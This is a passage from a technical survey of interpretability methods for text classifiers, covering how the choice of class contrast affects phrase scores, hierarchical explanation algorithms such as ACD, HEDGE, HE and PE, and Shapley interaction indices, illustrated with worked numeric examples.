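| "the family" | (2, 2, −1) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "was also there" | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *own score* is the only one of the four that includes the shared part, so "was also there" gets a 1 even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. It is still a useful starting point because the other comparisons all use the same list of class scores. An analyst who stores the whole list can change the comparison later without rerunning the network.

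The score for a *class against the rest* depends on which other classes the classifier has. If 35 of 40 relations have nothing to do with families, they dominate the average, and "the family" gets a high score for "siblings" even though it fits "parents" equally well. Nur'aini and colleagues use this comparison for attention heads. Methods that rerun the network can instead use the log-odds of the class:

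$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log\sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j}$$

This gives more weight to competing classes with high logits, so the 35 irrelevant relations have little effect. CD cannot decompose the log-odds directly because its rules only apply up to the logits.

A *named contrast* suits most questions about a single prediction, because people usually want to know why the classifier predicted one label instead of another. For a misclassified text, the natural choice of j is the correct label. For a correctly classified text, j can be the class with the second-highest logit on the whole text. In relation extraction, a contrast with "no relation" shows why the network found a relation at all, and a contrast with "parents" shows why it chose "siblings" among the family relations. The phrase "the family" might score high in the first contrast and zero in the second. Scores also add across contrasts,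 so a phrase's score for siblings against parents plus its score for parents against employer equals its score for siblings against employer.

The *strongest-rival margin* is the network's output for the predicted class minus its highest output for any other class, so the rival class can differ from phrase to phrase. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) uses this margin in HEDGE, a method that divides a text into smaller and smaller phrases and feeds each one to the network by itself. The margin measures how far the phrase alone is from the decision boundary, and it is positive exactly when the network would give the phrase the same label as the whole text. This makes the score of a single phrase easy to interpret, but Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE only on SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews with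 two classes each. With two classes there is only one possible rival, so their good results don't show how the margin behaves when the rival can change.

As with direct feed in general, the margin in HEDGE needs to be checked on the empty input, because Chen and colleagues do not subtract the output for an empty text. If the biases alone make one class's logit 2 higher than the others, a phrase with no effect on any logit still gets a margin of +2 when that class is the prediction.

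### A false interaction from a changing rival

The strongest-rival margin is misleading as a measure of interactions. In a purely additive model, each word adds fixed amounts to the logits and no word affects another. In one such model with three classes, word a adds (1, 2, 0) and word b adds (1, 0, 2). Together they add (2, 2, 2), a tie that a third word breaks by adding (1, 0, 0). The logits of the whole text are (3, 2, 2), so the model predicts class 1.

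| Comparison for class 1 | Word a | Word b | Phrase "a b" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Against the average of the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against class 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Against class 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the strongest rival | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

The strongest rival to class 1 is class 2 for word a and class 3 for word b, and both words have a margin of −1. The phrase has a margin of 0, which gives an interaction of 0 − (−1) − (−1) = +2. A reader would conclude that the two words each count against class 1 but cancel each other's effect when they occur together, though the model contains no such interaction.

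In any additive model, the false interaction equals

$$\max_{j \neq k} s_j(a) + \max_{j \neq k} s_j(b) - \max_{j \neq k}\big[s_j(a) + s_j(b)\big]$$

This error is never negative, because the maximum of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the maxima. It can therefore only make the words appear to support the predicted class more strongly together than separately. In a model with real interactions, it can hide a negation. If the true interaction between a and b in favour of class 1 were −1.5 against both rivals, the margins would give an interaction of +0.5.

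Own scores, named contrasts and averages over the rest avoid the problem because they are fixed weighted sums of the class scores, and such a sum has no interaction if none of the class scores has one. Log-odds and probabilities can have an interaction even then. If a network with no biases reads a alone, b alone, both and neither, the log-odds of class 1 give a false interaction of +0.87, and probabilities give one of +0.18.

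Anyone who prefers to display the margin can guard against the error by recording the strongest rival class for each of the two parts and for the whole phrase. If the same class was strongest all three times, the interaction equals that of a named contrast with that class and is safe to report. Otherwise, it is better to pick one rival, usually the runner-up on the whole text, and recompute the interaction from the stored class scores.

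### Hierarchies that differ by class

The choice of class also affects methods that build a hierarchy of phrases, because these methods use scores to decide which parts to join. Singh and colleagues' hierarchical procedure, ACD, uses the CD scores for one class at a time, so the same input has a different hierarchy for each class. This complicated their test of whether hierarchies stay stable when an image is changed slightly to fool the network. Such changes alter the predicted class, so they had to compare hierarchies for both the original and the new prediction and average the results.

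Singh and colleagues' best example of comparing classes is a photograph of an ice hockey player, which the image classifier VGG-16 labels "puck". They plot each image patch's CD scores for the five classes with the highest logits. ACD first finds separate patches on the puck and on the player's skates, but none of these patches scores clearly higher for "puck" than for the other four classes. The "puck" score rises clearly above the others only after the two patches merge, which suggests that the network uses skates as supporting evidence for pucks. A plot of the "puck" score alone would have shown it rising as the patches grew, but not that the top classes had similar scores before the merge.

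Singh and colleagues used only two-class sentiment in their text experiments, so this evidence comes from images. For text, it supports plotting the scores for a few leading classes side by side before reducing them to one number.

### Relation extraction on TACRED

The main results on text with many classes come from Jin and colleagues, who applied their methods to TACRED. They explained only correct predictions of a label other than "no relation", so the results do not cover errors or missed relations. Their networks also performed worse than those for sentiment, with F1 scores of 0.64 for the LSTM and 0.68 for BERT. As on Yelp, they measured the correlation between word scores and the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model.

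| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.798 | 0.735 |
| SCD | 0.798 | 0.682 |
| Occlusion | 0.765 | 0.576 |
| Average over training sentences | 0.532 | 0.766 |
| GradSHAP | 0.297 | 0.665 |
| ACD | 0.203 | 0.029 |
| Direct feed | 0.199 | 0.577 |
| CD | 0.005 | 0.651 |

On BERT, plain occlusion comes within 0.033 of SOC. The gap on SST-2 phrases was 0.255, so sampling the neighbouring words helps much less here, at least for single words. This may be because a relation often depends on one word, such as "sister", that has much the same effect in most contexts. On the LSTM, SOC clearly beats occlusion, but averaging over training sentences does better still.

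CD's correlation is 0.651 on the LSTM but almost zero on BERT. The cause is again more likely to be the adaptation of CD to transformers than a general problem with multi-class outputs, which would have affected both networks.

The linear coefficients are an even less certain standard here than for sentiment, because word order can determine which person is the parent and which is the child. Jin and colleagues justify the comparison only when the linear model is accurate.

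TACRED has no human labels for phrases, so phrase scores can't be correlated with them as they were for SST-2. Jin and colleagues instead extracted patterns from the networks by building a hierarchy for each text and keeping phrases that scored above a threshold. With SCD, the LSTM's pattern for "siblings" was "a sister" followed by a comma and the placeholder for the second person. CD did not find this pattern in the same sentence. With SOC, they found "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation for the relation between an organisation and its leading members, and "tribal member from" followed by a country for a person's origin.

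These patterns are plausible, but they are selected examples, and there is no count of how often each one leads the network to the right relation. A pattern's score for one relation also needs to be compared with its scores for the others, because "chief engineer of the" might support a relation about job titles just as strongly.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations of the LSTM's predictions by how much each would make them trust the model. They displayed phrase scores as strongest-rival margins and built the hierarchies automatically. SCD ranked highest, well ahead of CD and direct feed (p < 10⁻⁶). All four methods used the same margin, so the ranking does not show whether people would understand a named contrast better. If the margin also determined which phrases were joined, some hierarchies may contain false interactions of the kind described above.

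### Topic classification on 20 Newsgroups

Poerner and colleagues repeated the hybrid-document test on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty subjects. The network reads ten sentences from different posts and predicts one topic. A hit means that the top word for that topic comes from a post on the same topic. They discarded the 14% to 20% of documents where the network predicted a topic that none of the sentences came from. The table gives the percentage of hits for three of their five networks.

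| Method | GRU | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 85 | 83 | 89 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 82 | 79 | 89 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 79 | 77 | 84 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 78 | 54 | 82 |
| Gradient times input, from the logit | 79 | 59 | 89 |
| Gradient times input, from the probability | 78 | 59 | 81 |
| Length of the gradient, from the logit | 45 | 25 | 79 |
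| Random word | 20 | 22 | 21 |

With the LSTM, the length of the gradient does hardly better than choosing a word at random, probably because it has no sign.

Unlike on Yelp, using the probability instead of the logit brings no gain here, and it lowers the result by eight points on the convolutional network. With twenty classes, the gradient of a probability compares the predicted topic with all the others, weighted by their current probabilities. A word can then score highly because it lowers the logit of the strongest competing topic, even if the word comes from a post on a third topic. The test counts such a word as a miss, although it did raise the probability of the predicted topic. The logit is therefore better for finding passages that belong to a topic, but the test cannot show that it better explains why the classifier chose one topic over another.

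All of these methods score single words, but two of them use phrases to compute the scores. One deletes each run of seven consecutive words and scores a word by the average effect of deleting the runs that contain it. For the LSTM, this raises the hit rate from 54% to 77%. Posts often repeat their topic words, and a wider window is more likely to remove several of them at once.

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced as a version of LIME for text, feeds 3,000 random runs of one to six words to the network and fits a linear function to the outputs. It is therefore based on direct feed, and its high hit rates suggest that short phrases on their own produce usable scores for many classes. LIMSSE loses this advantage when the evidence is spread over a longer distance. In a second experiment, where networks predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, LIMSSE gave the subject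 of the sentence the highest score in only 62% to 67% of the correctly predicted cases. Always choosing the last word before the verb does equally well, while relevance propagation reached 86% to 91%.

Hybrid documents avoid a problem with human judgements, which is that annotators can miss words the network uses. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts on electronics, so a network can learn it as a sign of that topic. One of the explanations marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator had not. Scoring against the annotator's list would count this as an error, even though the explanation may describe the network correctly. However, a sentence from an electronics post may contain no evidence of its topic, and Poerner and colleagues advise against relying on the absolute percentages.

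The same set-up could test phrase scores by checking whether the highest-scoring five-word phrase comes from a post on the predicted topic. A hybrid document has several known topics, so it can also test contrasts. The contrast between electronics and medicine should usually be positive for phrases from electronics posts and negative for phrases from medical ones. The existing phrase-level evidence for more than two classes, including the TACRED results and the experiments by Hsu and colleagues on news topics, consists mostly of selected examples and small user studies. These tests would fill a gap, because none of that evidence checks a phrase score for a particular class against a known answer.

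### Contrasts between probabilities

*Shapley in Context* (2026) explains classifiers of financial text by computing separate Shapley values for the probability p_i of each class i. To explain why a prediction moved from class j to class i, it subtracts the values for j from those for i. Because Shapley values are linear, the result equals the Shapley value of p_i − p_j. The method can score single words or longer phrases.

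One example uses FinBERT, a version of BERT for finance with the classes positive, neutral and negative. The paper weights the three probabilities by +1, 0 and −1 and adds them to get an expected sentiment, which contrasts positive with negative. A sentence about a company's "strong earnings for this quarter" has an expected sentiment of 0.94. This falls to −0.04 when "strong" is removed and the rest is replaced with neutral wording. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98.

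This works well for ordered classes, but the neutral class disappears from the explanation. A text that is certainly neutral and one that is equally likely to be positive or negative both have an expected sentiment of 0, so a phrase that changes the first into the second would get a score of 0.

The difference between two classes' probabilities can also change because of a third class. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the first two classes have probabilities of 67% and 24%. If a phrase raises only the third logit, from 0 to 3, the first two probabilities fall to 24% and 9%. The difference between them shrinks from 42 to 15 percentage points, although the phrase did not favour either class over the other and their logits still differ by 1. Logits are therefore better for explaining a choice between two classes, and probabilities for explaining how confident the classifier was overall.

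### Classifiers that assign several labels

Some classifiers can give a text several labels at once, such as "sport" and "business". They usually apply a separate sigmoid to each logit instead of one softmax to all of them. Adding the same positive number to every logit then raises every probability, so the shared part of a phrase's scores matters. If both logits start at 0 and "transfer fee" adds 2 to each, both probabilities rise from 50% to 88%. The phrase's contrast between the two labels is zero, so it doesn't reflect this increase.

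When a classifier has a separate sigmoid for each label, the label's own logit is the right score, because the sigmoid already compares the label's presence with its absence. Each label needs its own explanation. Poerner and colleagues suggest using a single sigmoid for two-class problems too, because a word's score for one class is then the negative of its score for the other.

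## Choosing which phrases to show

A scoring method does not determine which phrases to score. A 20-word sentence has 210 runs of adjacent words and 1,048,576 subsets, far too many to read. Grammar does not settle the choice either. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), which looks for the phrases that make a prompt ambiguous, notes that natural language has no canonical division into non-overlapping units of meaning.

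Many methods narrow the choice of phrases with a hierarchy. Single words are at the bottom, the whole text is at the top, and each larger group joins two smaller ones. For 20 words, such a hierarchy has only 39 groups (the 20 words and 19 larger ones). However, there are 1,767,263,190 ways to build one from adjacent words, so an algorithm has to find a good hierarchy without trying them all. It can take the hierarchy from a parser, merge words into larger and larger groups, or split the text into smaller and smaller ones.

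### Parse trees

Du and colleagues choose phrases for REAT with a parser, which divides a sentence into grammatical phrases without running the classifier. They do this because searching all segments would return many that overlap. The parser divides "The movie does n't serve up lot of laughs" into "The movie", "does n't serve up" and "lot of laughs". The reader sees a level of words, a level of phrases and sometimes a level of clauses. Here, the negation and the words it negates are in different phrases, so their joint effect appears only at the clause level.

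The parse tree is the same for every classifier, so any difference in phrase scores between two classifiers comes from the networks. This makes the tree a good choice for comparing them. For the same reason, the tree cannot reveal a group of words that a network treats as a unit but the grammar does not.

Scores designed for parse trees may be better for phrases than for words. In a master's thesis, Ballestero Ribó tested integrated directional gradients, a method that scores the phrases of a parse tree, on a BERT hate-speech classifier. The method's phrase scores did well on measures of faithfulness, but its word scores were less faithful than those of integrated gradients and SHAP.

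Grammatical units also have uses beyond classification. During training, *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward for a language model's answer among its parts. It uses grammatical phrases for medium-length answers and sentences for long ones, and treats this choice as a setting to tune. It computes the shares with Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in predefined groups.

Restricting Shapley values to a tree can break some of their mathematical guarantees. *SyntaxShap* (2024), which explains a language model's next word, only considers combinations of words that fit the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram linking each word to the one it depends on. As a result, it doesn't satisfy two of the four Shapley axioms. Its scores don't add up to the model's output, and it guarantees equal treatment only for words at the same level of the tree.

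### Merging upwards with ACD

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), by Singh and colleagues, grows phrases from single words:

1. Score each word with CD and put it in a queue, with its score as its priority.
2. Take the groups with the highest priorities out of the queue and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, on either side. Put the enlarged phrases in the queue. The priority of each is its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
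4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For sentiment, stop once the selected groups cover all the words.

A threshold k determines how many groups leave the queue in each round. Singh and colleagues set it to 90 for text and 95 for images. They write that they select all groups "within k%" of the highest-scoring one, but their pseudo-code selects by percentile. If three groups have priorities of 2, 0.5 and 0, the 90th percentile is 1.7, so only the first group leaves. Read literally, "within 90%" of the top score would include everything above 0.2, so the second group would leave too. The example below uses the percentile.

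The algorithm works with any phrase score, so we can run it on the "not very good" table using direct-feed scores instead of CD scores. Here the queue ranks groups by the absolute value of their priority.

| Round | Queue, with size of priority | Group added | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 2, not 0.5, very 0 | good | +2 |
| 2 | very good 1, not 0.5, very 0 | very good | +3 |
| 3 | not very good 5, not 0.5, very 0 | not very good | −2 |

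The last group covers the whole text, so the algorithm stops. The reader sees that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then reverses the phrase. Singh and colleagues use the same hierarchy to introduce their method.

They mention only the highest scores and do not say whether to ignore the sign. Their SST example shows strongly positive and strongly negative phrases in one hierarchy, which suggests that they ignore it. If the queue instead uses signed scores for the predicted class, negative, it adds "not" first, then "very" and "not very", and finally the whole text, so "very good" never appears.

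Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. Extending "very good" with "not" changes the score by −5, of which −0.5 is the score of "not" alone and −4.5 is the interaction. The word's own effect is larger when its sentiment is strong. If "superb" always adds 4 to the output, adding it to any neighboring phrase gets a priority of 4, even though the two don't interact. ACD can therefore join words that the network treats separately. Also subtracting the added word's score would correct this without extra runs, because ACD has already scored every word.

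### Diagnosing a wrong prediction

Singh and colleagues used ACD to examine a review that their SST classifier, an LSTM, wrongly labelled positive. The hierarchy correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score turned positive only when the two phrases merged. Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

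That conclusion needs one more calculation, because the merged phrase could be positive without any interaction. If its two parts scored +3 and −2, for example, simple addition would give +1. Telling the two cases apart requires subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the merged phrase, but the paper shows the scores as colours. The distinction affects how to fix the classifier, since simple addition means the network gives too much weight to the praise or too little to the complaint, while an interaction means it mishandles the combination. Even so, the hierarchy narrowed the search to a single merge, which a list of word scores could not have done.

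ACD can also summarise what a classifier has learned. Singh and colleagues ran it on every sentence in the SST validation set and averaged each phrase's scores over the hierarchies that contained it. The top phrases of five tokens included "a pretty amazing accomplishment." for positive and "ultimately a pointless endeavour." for negative. The most negative single words included "sleep", presumably because reviewers say dull films put them to sleep.

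### Splitting downwards with HEDGE

HEDGE, by Chen and colleagues, starts with the whole text and cuts it into smaller and smaller spans. At each step it considers every possible cut in every current span, estimates the interaction between the two sides, and makes the cut where the interaction is lowest. After n − 1 cuts, each of the n words is on its own. The interaction between neighbouring spans a and b is

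$$\phi(a,b)=\sum_{S} w_S\big[f(S\cup\{a,b\})-f(S\cup\{a\})-f(S\cup\{b\})+f(S)\big]$$

where f is the probability of the predicted class, S runs over sets of other spans, and the weights w_S add up to 1. The number of sets doubles with every additional span, so Chen and colleagues only use spans close to a and b (their setting is m = 2). HEDGE then scores each span alone, using the strongest-rival margin.

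Chen and colleagues argue that splitting works better than merging because a merging algorithm starts with many small groups, which makes its estimates of interactions less accurate. They add that early errors carry over into the larger groups. In "a waste of good performance", merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top level, while splitting found "waste of good" earlier. This is only one example, and early errors affect splitting too, since HEDGE can never show a phrase that crosses an earlier cut.

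They also compared HEDGE and ACD on an LSTM with a measure they call cohesion. They took the words of an important phrase out of the text, put them back in random places, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. It fell further for HEDGE's phrases than for ACD's on both SST-2 and IMDB. This suggests that word order matters more within HEDGE's phrases, although scattering the words of a phrase that is more important overall would also tend to cause a larger fall.

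HEDGE can miss a natural phrase, such as "very good" in "not very good". The predicted class is negative, so the calculation reverses the signs of the table's outputs. The interaction between the two parts is 4.5 for a cut after "not" and 3.5 for a cut after "very". HEDGE therefore splits the text into "not very" and "good", and "very good" never appears. Using probabilities, as HEDGE does, gives interactions of 0.71 and 0.64 and the same cut. The interaction is smaller for the cut through "very good" because "very" and "good" reinforce each other in favour of the other class, which reduces the total.

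The reader can still see the negation in this hierarchy because "not very" has an output of −0.5 and "good" an output of +2, while the whole text has an output of −2.

### Strong interactions that look weak

HEDGE's published equation minimises the signed interaction, not its absolute value, so a strong interaction against the predicted class counts as the weakest of all. Suppose a review reads "hilarious, not very good", and "hilarious" adds 4 to the output whatever the other words are. "Not very good" contributes −2, so the output is 4 − 2 = 2 and the classifier predicts positive.

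| Cut | Interaction in favour of "positive" |
|---|---|
| hilarious / not very good | 0 |
| hilarious, not / very good | −4.5 |
| hilarious, not very / good | −3.5 |

HEDGE first separates "not" from "very good", although their interaction is the strongest in the text. When the interactions are calculated from probabilities, the three values are 0.28, −0.54 and −0.47, and HEDGE still makes the same cut first. Minimising the absolute value would instead separate "hilarious" from the rest and keep "not" with "very good". The earlier example would not change, because both of its interactions are positive.

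HEDGE is therefore least reliable for mixed reviews, where one passage opposes the predicted label. The code is worth checking before use to see whether it takes the absolute value. Chen, Zheng and Ji's *HEDGE* repository includes examples for an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on IMDB. It requires PyTorch 1.2.0, released in 2019, so it will probably need updating.

### Merging words that interact most

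Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, return to merging. Their method, HE, turns any word-scoring method into a hierarchical one. It measures how much the score of one group changes when the other group is absent:

$$\phi_{ij}=\big|A(g_i)-A_{-g_j}(g_i)\big|+\big|A(g_j)-A_{-g_i}(g_j)\big|$$

Here A(g_i) is the score of group g_i, and A with the subscript −g_j is the score of g_i without g_j. At each step, HE merges the pair of groups with the highest value, even if they are not adjacent. The absolute values avoid HEDGE's problem with signs.

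If A is leave-one-out, both terms equal the size of the ordinary interaction, measured with all the other words present. In "not very good", φ is 9 for "not" and "good", 3 for "not" and "very", and 1 for "very" and "good". HE therefore merges "not" with "good" first and adds "very" afterwards. The four ways of grouping these three words give different results:

| Method | First pair in the hierarchy | Output for that pair alone |
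|---|---|---|
| Parse tree | very good | +3 |
| ACD, ignoring signs | very good | +3 |
| HEDGE | not very | −0.5 |
| HE with leave-one-out | not … good | −1.5 |

ACD, HEDGE and HE all use the same classifier and the same eight outputs. ACD follows large changes in the output from one strong word to the next, HEDGE avoids separating words whose interaction supports the label, and HE searches the full text for the strongest interaction. HE is best at showing which words the network combines, but a reader may find adjacent words such as "very good" easier to understand than separated words such as "not … good".

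HE with leave-one-out calculates (n − 1)² interactions for n words. For 20 words, that is 361 interactions at about three classifier runs each, or roughly 1,080 runs. Ju and colleagues estimate that storing earlier outputs saves about half. The LIME version draws 2,000 altered texts per input and reuses them for every interaction. Ju and colleagues limited this version to ten levels to save time.

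Part of HE's advantage may come simply from grouping words, regardless of which words are grouped. In a deletion test, a version that merged groups at random did slightly better than plain leave-one-out on SST-2, but almost no better on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. A version that merged only adjacent groups did better than random merging on both datasets but worse than the full method.

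### A faster method with uncertain gains

In *PE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) try to avoid calculating so many interactions. They project BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits trees because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. One projection learns to place texts near a point that represents their class, and a second learns to reproduce dependency trees. PE then gives each pair of words a weight, which is lower when the pair contributes more to the output and higher when the words are farther apart in the first space or deeper in the second. It merges the pairs with the lowest weights first, much as one builds a minimum spanning tree.

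The paper describes the contributions as estimates of Shapley values, but it scores a single word by leave-one-out, which gives the words of "not very good" quite different scores from their Shapley values. The merging criterion also has no term for the interaction between two words, so a pair with a large joint effect can merge early even if its words act independently.

The table compares deletion results from both papers. The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points the probability of the predicted class fell after the researchers deleted the top 20% of words. The last column shows how long it took to build one hierarchy for a Yelp review, as measured in the PE paper.

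| Method | SST-2, by Ju and colleagues | Rotten Tomatoes, by Chen, Li and colleagues | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 42.0 | – | – |
| LIME | 55.8 | – | – |
| ACD | 39.0 | – | – |
| HEDGE | 44.1 | 13.4 | 70.3 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 56.3 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| HE with LIME | 61.9 | 19.5 | 20.4 |
| PE | – | 35.2 | 2.2 |

PE clearly beats the older methods in its own paper, but their scores there are suspiciously low. Both papers explain BERT classifiers of short film reviews, and the SST sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes. Yet HE with LIME scores 61.9 in the other paper and only 19.5 in PE's, where even PE scores lower than plain leave-one-out does in the other paper. Differences between the classifiers or the implementations must account for much of this, so it is unclear whether PE explains BERT better than HE does.

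The deletion test also provides little evidence about PE's phrases, because Chen, Li and colleagues choose which words to delete without using the hierarchy. They score each word by its leave-one-out effect and its position in the two spaces. Removing the leave-one-out effect hurt the results more than removing either projection.

The speed gain is more convincing. According to the paper's text, PE is six times as fast as HE with LIME, although the measured times imply a factor of nine. These times exclude training the projections, which took five passes through the data for the classes and 40 for the grammar. PE therefore makes most sense for explaining many predictions of the same classifier.

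*Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models* proposes HETSG, which also saves time by avoiding a check of every pair of words. It first finds the important positions in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction. The paper reports that HETSG performs better and runs faster than its baselines on six datasets and three models.

### Long texts

For a text of several pages, even a fast word-level hierarchy is impractical and hard to read. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces MExGen, which first scores paragraphs or retrieved documents, then sentences, phrases and words. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units, and the user can exclude units such as punctuation. MExGen explains generated text, but the same procedure can explain a classifier's output.

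*AttriBoT* (2024) also goes from coarse to fine. It removes one paragraph at a time, discards the paragraphs with little effect, and scores the remaining sentences within the shortened text. It assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one.

This assumption can fail for reviews. If one sentence of a paragraph raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing the paragraph changes nothing, and the method discards two important sentences. Like occlusion, the method can also miss repeated points. One safeguard is to also score each paragraph by direct feed and keep it if either score is large. Checking a few of the discarded paragraphs sentence by sentence can also catch opposing sentences.

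*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users group words before the program scores them. Participants in the study rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. Manual grouping suits a lawyer or doctor who already knows which clauses or symptoms belong together. It is less suitable for discovering unexpected combinations, because the user has to think of the group first.

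### Matching the method to the text and the model

For a sentence of up to about 20 words, a phrase-search algorithm may be unnecessary. Direct feed can score all 210 spans of a 20-word sentence in one or two batches, using only the model's outputs. The analyst can then calculate the interaction at every possible split and show the phrases where it is largest. This takes fewer runs than HE and cannot miss a phrase of adjacent words because of an early merge or cut. Its main weakness is that direct feed gives the model unnatural fragments, so the few selected phrases are worth checking with occlusion or SOC.

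A parse tree is the better choice when the phrases must stay the same across several classifiers or when each score takes many runs, as with SOC.

ACD with CD scores is most natural for an LSTM. With another phrase score, it also works on models that only return outputs. Either way, ranking phrases by interaction is better than ranking them by the original priority.

For texts of a few dozen words, HE with leave-one-out is a reasonable default when only the transformer's outputs are available, especially if the important words may be far apart. HEDGE is an alternative when the displayed phrases must consist of adjacent words, provided the code uses absolute interactions. PE needs both the model's word vectors and training data. For texts of several hundred words or more, it is better to select the important paragraphs or sentences first and build a hierarchy only within them.

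## Finding groups of words that are not adjacent

Methods that score only runs of adjacent words have trouble when a negation is far from the word it reverses. In "I do not think that this film is good", the shortest run containing both "not" and "good" has seven words. Feeding that run to a classifier gives one score for all seven words, but does not show whether "not" or "think" reverses "good". The sentence's nine words form 511 groups, only 45 of which are runs of adjacent words.

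In the PE paper, Chen and colleagues give the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness". They consider "even" and "sorrow" vital to the positive label, although three words separate them. Calculating the interaction at every split of the sentence would show that "even" interacts with the words after it, but not that "sorrow" is the important one among them.

### The Shapley interaction index

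The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of two words over all possible sets of other words. For words i and j in a text of n words, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the ordinary interaction when the words in T are also present. The weights add up to 1, and every size of T has the same total weight.

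In "not very good", "very" is the only word outside the pair "not" and "good". Without "very", the interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. With it, the interaction is −2 + 0.5 − 3 + 0 = −4.5. Each case has weight ½, so the index is −3.75.

| Pair | Interaction without the third word | Interaction with it | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not … good | −3 | −4.5 | −3.75 |
| not, very | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
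| very, good | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The separated pair has by far the largest index. The two adjacent pairs interact much less.

### What the different indices guarantee

The Shapley value is the only word score that satisfies a short list of natural properties, but *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that these properties no longer determine a unique index when pairs also get scores. This leaves three competing indices. All three treat interchangeable words equally and give zero to any group containing a word that never affects the output, and when two models are added together, their scores add too. The indices differ in whether the scores add up to the output and in how they handle interactions of more than two words.

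| Words | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| very | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| not, very | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| not … good | −3.75 | −3.5 | −3.75 |
| very, good | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Sum** | **−6.25** | **−2** | **−2** |

The *Shapley interaction index* gives single words their ordinary Shapley values. These already add up to the output of −2, so adding the pair scores makes the total too large. The pair scores are therefore best read separately, not as shares of the output.

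*Shapley-Taylor* scores do add up to the output. The method gives each word its direct-feed score and divides the rest of the output among the pairs. In the example, the three words together have an effect of −1.5 beyond the effects of the single words and pairs, and each pair receives a third of it. Tsai and colleagues object that the method favours the largest groups too much.

The scores from *Faith-Shap* also add up to the classifier's output. The method chooses the word and pair scores that best predict the outputs for all subsets of the words, weighting the subsets as in the regression on single words that yields Shapley values. In the example, its predictions are exact for the empty and full texts and off by 0.25 for each of the other six subsets. Shapley-Taylor predicts the output for each single word exactly but is off by 0.5 for every pair, so its total squared error is twice as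 large. Faith-Shap therefore summarizes the classifier better, but Shapley-Taylor's single-word scores are easier to interpret.

The Shapley-Taylor index can also explain where a word's Shapley value comes from. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how much one word changes the attribution of another. For Shapley values, this method gives each word in a pair half of the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. The Shapley value of "good", 0.5, splits into 2 for the word alone, −1.75 from the presence of "not" and +0.25 from the presence of "very". This split helps explain a weak word score, because 0.5 on its own doesn't show that the classifier treats "good" as strongly positive.

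With gradient-based attribution methods, two words can affect each other's scores by different amounts. For example, "not" may change the score of "good" more than "good" changes the score of "not".

### Why exact calculation stops at short texts

Computing these indices exactly, like computing exact Shapley values, requires the classifier's output for every subset of words, so each additional word doubles the number of runs. Sampling reduces the number of runs, but there are still many groups to score. A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs and over 20 million groups of three.

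The Python package shapiq computes Shapley interactions. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used it in *SPEX* to estimate Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scores. They point out that shapiq's published benchmarks include no dataset with more than 20 features. In their tests on reviews, they could calculate scores for pairs of words in texts of up to 63 words, for groups of three in texts of up to 31 words, and for groups of four in texts of up to 15 words.

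### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, reduce the work by checking each pair in only two contexts. Their method, Archipelago, has four steps:

1. Calculate the interaction of each pair once with all other words present and once with an underscore in place of every other word. Square the two results and average them.
2. Keep the pairs with the highest averages. For their SST examples, Tsang and colleagues kept three.
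3. Merge pairs that share a word into larger groups. Each remaining word forms its own group.
4. Score each group by keeping only its words, with underscores elsewhere, and subtracting the output for a text of nothing but underscores.

The last step extends direct feed to words that need not be adjacent. The search reuses many runs for several pairs, so it takes n² + n + 2 runs for a sentence of n words, or 422 for a 20-word sentence.

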